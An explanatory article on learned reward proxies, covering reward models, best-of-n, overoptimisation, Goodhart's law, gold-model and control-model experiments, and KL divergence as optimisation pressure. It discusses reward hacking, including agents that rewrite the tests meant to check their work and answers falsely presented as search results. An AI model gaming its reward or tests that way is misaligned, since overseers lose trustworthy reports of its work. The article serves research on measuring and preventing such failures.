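# Learned proxies for unobservable targets and how their divergence is measured

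## What a learned proxy is and why its target cannot be observed

A learned proxy is a model that predicts a quantity, called the target, that people want to improve but cannot observe directly or easily. Engineers fit the proxy to whatever evidence they have about the target, then search for outputs that score well on the proxy. The best-known example is training language models on human preferences, where the target is roughly what a person would approve of on reflection, and the proxy is a neural network that gives each answer a single score. Any such network is wrong about some answers. It is hard to find out how wrong it is, and whether optimising for its score makes the error worse, because that would require comparing its scores with the target.

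### From two answers to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. No formula defines a good summary, and critics had long complained that the usual automatic score, ROUGE, tracks human judgement poorly. The team therefore used human judgements. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the model in training, and a labeller picked the better summary in each pair. They released a dataset of 64,832 of these choices.

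A choice between two summaries gives an order and no score. To get scores, the team took a copy of the summarising model, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained the result to predict the labellers' choices. This network is the reward model. The link between its scores and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

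$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller will choose the first. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chooses the first summary, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeller chooses the second, it is 1.31, and the next update narrows the difference between the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

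Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would have given the same 0.73. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. A reward of 1.5 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0.

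According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that one number captures everything that matters about an answer, and that it makes no difference which labeller chooses. Real preferences often violate all three assumptions. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues proved that in such cases the fit converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real preferences, where closeness is averaged over the pairs that people compared, so pairs that nobody compared carry no weight. The Bradley–Terry objective was still the most common one for reward models in 2026, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

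Engineers can use a reward model to optimise the policy, the system whose outputs they want to improve. The simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy (the policy before any optimisation), scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires n generations for every answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, with this reward:

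$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The second term penalizes the policy for making an output more probable than it was under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points of reward. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

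Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the same steps to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later pipelines in which an AI judge replaces the labellers, and others in which a program, such as a unit test or a mathematics checker, gives the reward. The program is still a proxy for good work, though not a learned one.

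### Four ways a target can be hidden

Cost is the mildest obstacle. If the target is simply what labellers prefer, it can be observed by asking them, but the training set for the summaries took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every output it tries. Single choices are also noisy. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human labels too expensive for the many precise measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of labellers.

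Some targets cannot be observed when labels are collected because they depend on later events. Early in the InstructGPT project, labellers marked whether an output was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. A toxic paragraph does harm in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. Collecting more labels would not have helped, because the text had not yet been used. The team instead asked narrower questions that labellers could answer from the text itself, such as whether it denigrates a protected class.

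A labeller may also answer immediately but wrongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people sometimes reward confidence in an incorrect answer. A reward model that predicts their choices well will have learned to do the same. Hiring more labellers with the same weakness measures the mistake more precisely but does not correct it. Summaries of short posts largely avoid this problem because the labeller can read the post. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it is hardest to tell whether a system does what its designers intended on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate.

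The last difficulty is that the target may have no exact definition. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which Ouyang and colleagues said was what they really cared about. The reward model and the final test therefore rested on different definitions of a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Even a summary raises the problem in a small way, since someone has to decide how much coverage is worth an extra line, and no measurement can settle that.

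"What a person would approve of on reflection" has all four of these problems. An experiment that replaces labellers with something measurable imitates the problem of cost quite closely, but the other three much less closely.

### Prediction error and error after selection

The usual test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the labeller chose. InstructGPT's reward models did so 72.4% of the time for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. That is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so by this test the proxy predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would.

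This test measures ordinary prediction error, averaged over a fixed distribution of outputs. But optimisation selects for high proxy scores, and a score can be high either because the answer is good or because prediction error has raised it.

Take five answers to one question, with invented numbers:

| Answer | Target score | Error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.7 | 1.4 |
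| C | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The errors add up to zero, so both columns of scores have a mean of 0.5 and the proxy is right on average. Best-of-n with n = 5 picks B, which gains 0.9 over a random pick when measured by the proxy, but the real gain is 0.2. The difference of 0.7 is the proxy–target gap, and it equals B's error. Picking B instead of A also gives a regret of 0.3.

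*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this kind of disappointment should be expected whenever people rank options by uncertain estimates and take the top one at face value, even if every estimate is unbiased. The size of the effect depends on the number of options. Suppose all the answers are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest of five scores then overstates that answer's true quality by 1.16 on average, the highest of 100 by 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2. The proxy and its accuracy on held-out data are the same in all three cases.

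Random errors of this sort waste effort but don't make things worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the case where the target scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A higher proxy score then always means a higher expected target score, but the increase is smaller than the increase in the proxy score. If the target scores and errors have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point to the expected target score. A fall in the target score must therefore have another cause.

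One possible explanation is that training does more than pick from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning produces outputs unlike any that labellers compared, and the comparisons did not constrain the Bradley–Terry fit on such outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, but not necessarily elsewhere. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training the cars' policy to maximise average speed broke this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy.

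Stiennon and colleagues saw the same thing with human judges. They optimised policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions and preferences were negatively correlated. Some of a reward model's errors are also systematic. In a separate test on summaries that labellers had edited to improve them, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias towards length reduces accuracy only slightly on a fixed set of summaries, but a policy can learn to exploit it in every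 summary it writes.

### Goodhart's law, overoptimisation and reward hacking

Economists faced this problem long before reward models existed. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply, which they could manage more directly. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

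The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), uses "target" for the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary of learned proxies is the proxy, not the hidden quantity. Goodhart's explanation depends on human reactions, because people governed by a rule have a reason to change their behaviour. With a reward model, the relationship between the score and the hidden quantity can fail without any such reaction, as an algorithm searches for high scores while the model's weights stay fixed.

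Gao and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to learned models and called the effect overoptimisation. Past some point, further optimising the proxy lowers the target score while the proxy score keeps rising. Reward hacking is a broader and less settled term. Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation among its synonyms or near relations, but they also count agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, where there may be no learned proxy at all. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies, including those that act at random, this holds only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition can't be used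 to distinguish a sound proxy from a poor one. Laidlaw and colleagues instead say that reward hacking has occurred when optimising a correlated proxy, whether learned or written by hand, leaves the true reward below that of the base policy.

The definitions can disagree about a single training run. Suppose the reference policy has a target score of 0. Training raises the target score to 0.8, but it then falls to 0.5 while the proxy score keeps rising. The run is overoptimised from the peak onwards, and the fall is enough to make the proxy hackable in Skalse's sense. By Laidlaw's threshold, no reward hacking has happened, because the target score is still above the reference policy's score of 0.

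## Experiments that put a measurable stand-in where the hidden target would be

Identifying when a training run became overoptimised requires target scores from every stage, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Researchers can get them afterwards by saving copies of the policy at intervals during training and paying people to compare the copies' answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a rigorous but slow and expensive test of a reward model. Many experiments therefore use a stand-in that returns a score immediately and that the experimenters agree to treat as the truth.

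### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and let its scores define what a good answer was. This was the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

1. The reference policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
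2. Gao and colleagues set 10% of the comparisons aside and trained proxies on the rest, as they would have done with human choices. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. The gold scores played no part in this step.
4. The gold model scored the outputs, so every level of optimisation had both a proxy score and a gold score.

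One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on a 12-million-parameter proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it returned an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions.

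These averages require many scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with openly available models and ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring those 12.5 million answers took about 700 GPU hours. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) followed the same design, using gold scores to compare policies trained against different proxies.

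Because the gold model supplies every label, the labels contain no mistakes. Any disagreement between the proxy and the gold model is therefore an error in the proxy, and it must come from too little data, too small a network or the training itself. The experiment leaves out everything that can go wrong before the labels exist. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, for example, the experiment treats those scores as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimisation, which their design does not capture.

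### How the settings shape the result

The labels are deterministic, meaning that the answer with the higher gold score is always labeled the winner. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer would win only 52% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random with these probabilities, but the results were noisier. However, deterministic labels give the proxy more consistent training data than people produce.

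Coste and colleagues trained proxies both on clean labels and on a version with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators, for which they cite rates of around 25%. The imitation is rough. If the wrong labels are chosen at random, obvious cases are as likely to be mislabeled as near ties, whereas people are more likely to disagree over near ties, or because they want different things from an answer.

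The gold model is larger than any of the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, so the gold model should also be too complex for the proxy to capture. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model and the smallest was one two-thousandth of its size. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because both barely beat chance.

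All the reward models in the 2022 experiment shared the GPT-3 architecture. The proxy was smaller than the model standing in for the hidden target, so it made errors from lack of capacity, but the two did not differ in kind. It may be easier to train a small network to imitate a larger one of the same architecture than to imitate a person, in which case the measured gap would be too small. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

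Scores from different models also need a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores to give the reference policy an average of 0, so a score measures the gain over that policy. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

Gao and colleagues also had to rescale the proxies' scores because the training labels were deterministic. Such labels treat the better answer as certain to win, so a proxy trained on them tends to spread its scores too far apart. It could rank every answer exactly as the gold model does and still show twice the gain, so part of the proxy–target gap would come only from a difference in units. They therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's real ones on a validation set. The constant is fitted to ordinary answers, so the measured gap still includes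 any exaggeration that appears only in heavily optimised answers, as it should.

Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the runs had finished. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the adjustments cannot have changed which answers it picked. Reinforcement learning was probably unaffected too, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. A KL penalty would have made the scale matter, since its coefficient β sets how much reward offsets each nat of divergence, but they set the penalty to zero in all but one group of runs.

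### Stand-ins that learn from people

The idea of treating a trained model as the truth is older than these experiments. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that benchmark makers could train a reward function on a large set of human data and use it as the true reward when evaluating algorithms trained on different or smaller data. They called this model a "proxy", although in such a benchmark it is the stand-in for the hidden target.

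Their argument for it was geometric. They had defined a distance between reward functions, running from 0 to 1, that obeys the triangle inequality. For a learned reward $\hat R$, a stand-in $S$ and the true reward $R$:

$$D(\hat R, R) \le D(\hat R, S) + D(S, R)$$

If the stand-in lies within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward lies 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The benchmark's makers have to establish the 0.05 only once, and every later comparison takes little effort. But they can establish it only by querying the true reward. When the target is what someone would approve of on reflection, they can't query it, so the distance between the stand-in and the target stays unknown.

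In Gleave's proposal, the learned rewards and the stand-in both come from human data, whereas in the gold-model design the proxy learns from the stand-in and never sees a human label. Bai and colleagues took the first approach, dividing their crowdworkers' comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the "train" model and scored them with the "test" model, much as a held-out dataset is used to detect overfitting. The models ranged across seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every run the two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the test model's scores fell below the train model's. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation than smaller ones.

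Bai and colleagues warn that these experiments are not conclusive, because both models may fail in the same places. Their paper contains a likely example, in which two answers are given to a question about American presidential elections. One is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search Google. The other is a fluent reply with subtle errors, falsely presented as the result of a search. The preference models strongly favoured the second. Two models trained on halves of the same data could easily share that mistake, and their scores would then agree.

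Comparing the train and test models can understate the proxy–target gap, because the models may share errors. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the target score, an error that both models share and an error private to each model, and that these parts are independent and normally distributed, with invented variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. When optimisation raises the train score by 1 point, the expected rise divides in proportion to the variances: 0.5 points of real improvement, 0.25 of shared error and 0.25 of private error. The test score is expected to rise by 0.75, the sum of the real improvement and the shared error. The expected gap between the two models is therefore 0.25, which captures only the private error, while the true proxy–target gap is 0.5.

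The same paper also used a stronger grader. In one set of runs, Bai and colleagues trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, then scored the results with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. By that measure, training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results. This was not a gold-model experiment, because the larger model had not labelled the smaller ones' data. Its scores are useful evidence only if they are closer to the target wherever the larger and smaller models disagree, which is hard to assume here. Almost all the text in the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter language models, so the small policies' answers were unlike the data used to train any of the reward models, including the grader. Another kind of stronger grader is a general language model that marks answers against a written rubric.

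### Control models in molecule design

Drug designers used a similar set-up earlier, training a classifier to predict whether a molecule acts on a chosen protein and then running a search algorithm to generate high-scoring molecules. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested whether such searches exploit faults in the classifier. They split each dataset in two and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "active".

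The first forest, which guided the search, was trained on one half of the data. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. If the second forest's score falls behind the first's, the search has found a quirk of the first model. If the third's score falls even further behind, the search has also found quirks of the half of the data used to train the first two. Bai's split cannot separate these causes because it has no second model trained on the same half.

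On all three proteins, the guiding score rose while both control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches exploited biases in the guiding forest, and they advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. Following this advice means training the third forest on examples that could have improved the first.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, disputed the conclusion. They set aside 10% of the molecules before training the forests, added close chemical relatives to get steadier estimates, and scored this enlarged set with all three forests. The gap appeared without any search. On the data for a protein called EGFR, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the guiding forest scored below 0.2 on the forest trained on the other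 half. They used the relationship between guiding and control scores to calculate what control scores to expect at each stage of a search. The actual control scores never fell below the expected range.

The datasets were small, with at most 842 molecules and in one case only 40 active ones, so two equally accurate forests could disagree about which molecules were best. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the forests agreed beforehand, started the searches from the held-out molecules, and found that the large gap did not return. Because they changed both the agreement and the starting point, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They also concede that the searches may still exploit biases in the original tasks. Some of the molecules that scored well on every forest were useless as drugs, a fault that no control model of this kind can detect.

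Their objection applies well beyond chemistry. A gap between a proxy and a control model is evidence that optimisation has made the errors worse only if it exceeds the gap on unoptimised outputs with the same proxy score. If it doesn't, the search has only selected errors that were already in the pool, like answer B in the five-answer example.

### Learned oracles and exact records

In materials science, biology and robotics, researchers often have a table of past experiments and no budget for many new ones. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects eight tasks for testing methods that must propose better designs from such a table alone. Researchers call whatever scores the proposals an oracle, and six of the tasks have exact oracles. Two of these oracles are tables of laboratory measurements showing how strongly every possible short DNA sequence binds to a protein. The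 others run a simulated robot or train the proposed neural network. The other two tasks, which involve superconductors and drug molecules, use a random forest as the oracle because a true score would require a physical experiment.

Trabucco and colleagues trained the random forest used as the superconductor oracle on 21,263 materials and gave the methods under test only 17,010 of them. The oracle's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with held-out measurements, compared with 0.71 for the drug oracle. The researchers accept that using a fallible oracle makes the benchmark less realistic, but consider the trade-off worthwhile.

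Unlike a gold model, these forests are used only for scoring, and the methods learn from real measurements. A method can therefore model the measurements well and still score lower where the oracle's predictions differ from them. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) found this mismatch particularly troublesome in a DNA task called UTR and replaced the real values in the training data with the oracle's predictions, which removes the mismatch by turning the task into a gold-model experiment.

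The oracle's errors can determine which method ranks first. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) ranked 12 methods for designing DNA and protein sequences, then retrained the oracle with different random seeds. On a fluorescent protein task, three different methods came first across five seeds. Changing the oracle's architecture altered the rankings more, with one method ranking first under one oracle and tenth under the two others.

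Retraining an oracle with a new seed changes the errors specific to that training run but not those that come from the data, so agreement between oracles did not guarantee accuracy either. On the UTR task, a method called BootGen ranked first under all five seeds, yet fewer than 30% of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility against the task's own data. The oracle gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made of a single repeated base, although the highest measured value in the dataset was 0.73.

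Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, report steadier results for 14 tasks in chemistry and materials science. They used an oracle only if it met accuracy thresholds fixed in advance. When they retrained the oracles with new seeds, the overall ranking of ten optimisers barely changed. They also ran the optimisers on recorded results alone, allowing only conditions that a laboratory had measured. The broad groups of good and bad optimisers stayed the same, but the exact order changed on some tasks. Much of the contrast with Surana and colleagues' results may come from differences in method. Xie and colleagues averaged over tasks and confined the optimisers to declared ranges, whereas Surana and colleagues ranked methods one task at a time, and some of those methods moved far from the data.

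Accuracy thresholds are a weaker safeguard than they look. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that a model can explain almost all the variation in the true scores and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. Even if a model badly overrates only one candidate in a thousand, the top pick from a pool of 100 can be one of them about a tenth of the time. Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates the model's use, in which the auditor repeatedly draws a pool, lets the model choose a candidate, and measures that candidate's true score. They tried this on tasks where they knew every true score, including 15,625 neural network designs. The results of 120 audit rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the searches turned out, while for R², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33.

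A learned oracle should be checked on the designs that optimisers propose. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark that replaces costly language-model tuning runs with small neural networks, checks those networks both on held-out settings and in the regions where optimisers query. Complete lookup tables and simulators need no such check, because they return the recorded or simulated outcome even for designs unlike any in the training data. The commute times in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's traffic simulator are an example. However, a table must cover every candidate, and a simulated outcome is only as relevant as the simulation.

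### The designs compared

| Design | What scores the outputs | What it makes visible | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | People comparing saved copies of the policy | Changes in human preference as optimisation proceeds | People can judge the outputs, and the budget covers enough comparisons |
| Gold model | A larger reward model that also labelled the proxy's data | The whole gap between the proxy and the source of its labels | The gold model's scores are the target |
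| Split data | A reward model trained on the other half of the human data | Errors private to one model | The two models share few errors |
| Control models | One model with a new seed and one with new data | Whether errors come from the training run or from the data | The experimenter knows how far the scores differed before optimisation |
| Stronger grader | A larger or more capable model that did not label the proxy's data | Errors that the grader avoids | The grader is closer to the target wherever the two disagree |
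| Learned oracle | A model fitted to more measurements than the optimiser sees | Failures of designs based on limited real data | The oracle is accurate on new designs |
| Lookup table | A measurement of every candidate | Exact regret | The set of candidates is small enough to measure in full |
| Simulator record | The outcome the simulator records | Exact simulated outcomes, even for unfamiliar behaviour | The recorded outcome is the one people care about |

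## Measuring optimisation pressure and the gap it opens

All of these designs produce two curves as optimisation proceeds, one of proxy scores and one of scores from the stand-in. Comparing the curves requires a measure of the gap between them, and plotting them requires a measure of optimisation pressure for the horizontal axis, usually KL divergence.

### KL divergence

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference policy is the average of the logarithm in Stiennon's penalty term:

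$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the optimised policy answers "yes" 75% of the time. "Yes" is now 1.5 times as likely and "no" half as likely, so the divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or 0.13 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this example.

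Large divergences are easier to picture as a filter. If a policy draws outputs from the reference policy until one passes a threshold, and a share $w$ of the reference policy's outputs would pass, the divergence is log(1/$w$). A divergence of 6 nats then corresponds to keeping about one output in 400, and 10 nats to keeping about one in 22,000.

### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n has a convenient formula, which Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020 and most later experiments adopted:

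$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive it by replacing each output's proxy score with its rank $u$, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. The rank of a single random output is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over this density, which equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That last average is $-1/n$.

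The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Each additional nat takes almost three times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie, but a language model can produce the same output twice. In the yes-or-no example, if the proxy prefers "yes", best-of-16 almost always returns "yes", and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the most likely output has a probability far below $1/n^2$. It is much too high once n is large enough for the samples to include the top-scoring output many times, because the true divergence then levels off while the formula keeps rising. For the prompt "What is the capital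 of France?", it was already too high when n was about 20.

Published best-of-n curves may therefore place some points too far to the right. The error is probably small for long, open-ended answers at moderate n. A large error is harder to rule out at n = 60,000, or for prompts with short answers such as "A sponge".

### The best possible policy for a given KL

Some policies gain more proxy score per nat than others. To find the best, maximise the expected proxy score minus the KL divergence divided by a constant β. The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential of its proxy score $\hat r$:

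$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta \hat r(y)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β follows the notation of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). It is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient in Stiennon's reward, so Stiennon's 0.1 corresponds to β = 10. Suppose "yes" and "no" each start at 50% and have proxy scores of 1 and 0. Then β = 1 raises the probability of "yes" to 73%, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the starting distribution, and β = 3 raises it to 95%, with a divergence of 0.50 nats.

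For a given KL divergence from the reference model, one policy has the highest expected proxy score. As the KL divergence grows, the target score may rise or fall, depending on how it covaries with the proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models cannot sample from this policy directly, because choosing even one word would require a sum over every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and best-of-n both approximate it. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a version of best-of-n that draws n from a Poisson distribution for each prompt. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of this version is within 0.007 nats of the optimum at the same expected proxy score.

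KL divergence also limits how much a policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider outputs whose target scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats can't raise the expected target score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its proxy. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.91 nats, which gives a limit of 3.4σ. With a perfect proxy it would gain about 3.2σ, so the limit is fairly tight. The square root in the limit is one reason to plot scores against √KL, as Gao and colleagues did when fitting curves to their results.

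### Why equal KL does not mean equal pressure

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. They concluded that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods.

One reason is that a policy can move away from the reference policy without gaining reward. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to settle on "Sure". That adds 0.69 nats without making the answers better or worse. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 adds. Best-of-n has less room for such drift because it only chooses among outputs of the unchanged reference policy.

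A small move away from the reference can also matter a great deal. Raising the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference and all worthless, one of which the proxy wrongly scores at 1. A policy 0.28 nats from the reference makes the overrated output less likely and has an average proxy score of 0.15. Another policy, only 0.013 nats away, makes that output more likely and averages 0.40.

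Wahi also works through a larger example, in which the same proxy leads three optimisation methods to different target scores. It has five possible outputs and two proxies with different faults:

| Output | Reference probability | Target score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
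| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates the commonest one, a. The reference policy's expected target score is 0.31. The first method is the exponential reweighting above, with β up to 20, and the second is best-of-n with n up to 4,096. The third imitates prompt editing by shifting probability along one fixed direction, up to a set limit. Wahi reports where each method ends. The same numbers also give the KL divergence at each end point, and the target scores when all three methods are about 1.2 nats from the reference:

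| Method, using proxy A | Highest target score | Target score at the end | KL at the end | Target score at 1.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 2.66 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 5.30 | 0.68 |
| Prompt steering | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.60 |

Most of the difference between the end points comes from unequal pressure. At 2.66 nats, best-of-n has a target score of 0.41, almost the same as reweighting. But some of the difference remains at equal KL. At 1.2 nats, all three methods have proxy scores between 0.79 and 0.80, but prompt steering has a clearly lower target score. It puts 11% of its probability on output e, compared with 4% for best-of-n.

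With proxy B, prompt steering cuts the target score from 0.31 to 0.04 within 0.44 nats, because the overrated output was common from the start. Wahi chose all these numbers, so the example shows only that such differences are possible, not that they are common in language models.

### Proxy score, n and training steps

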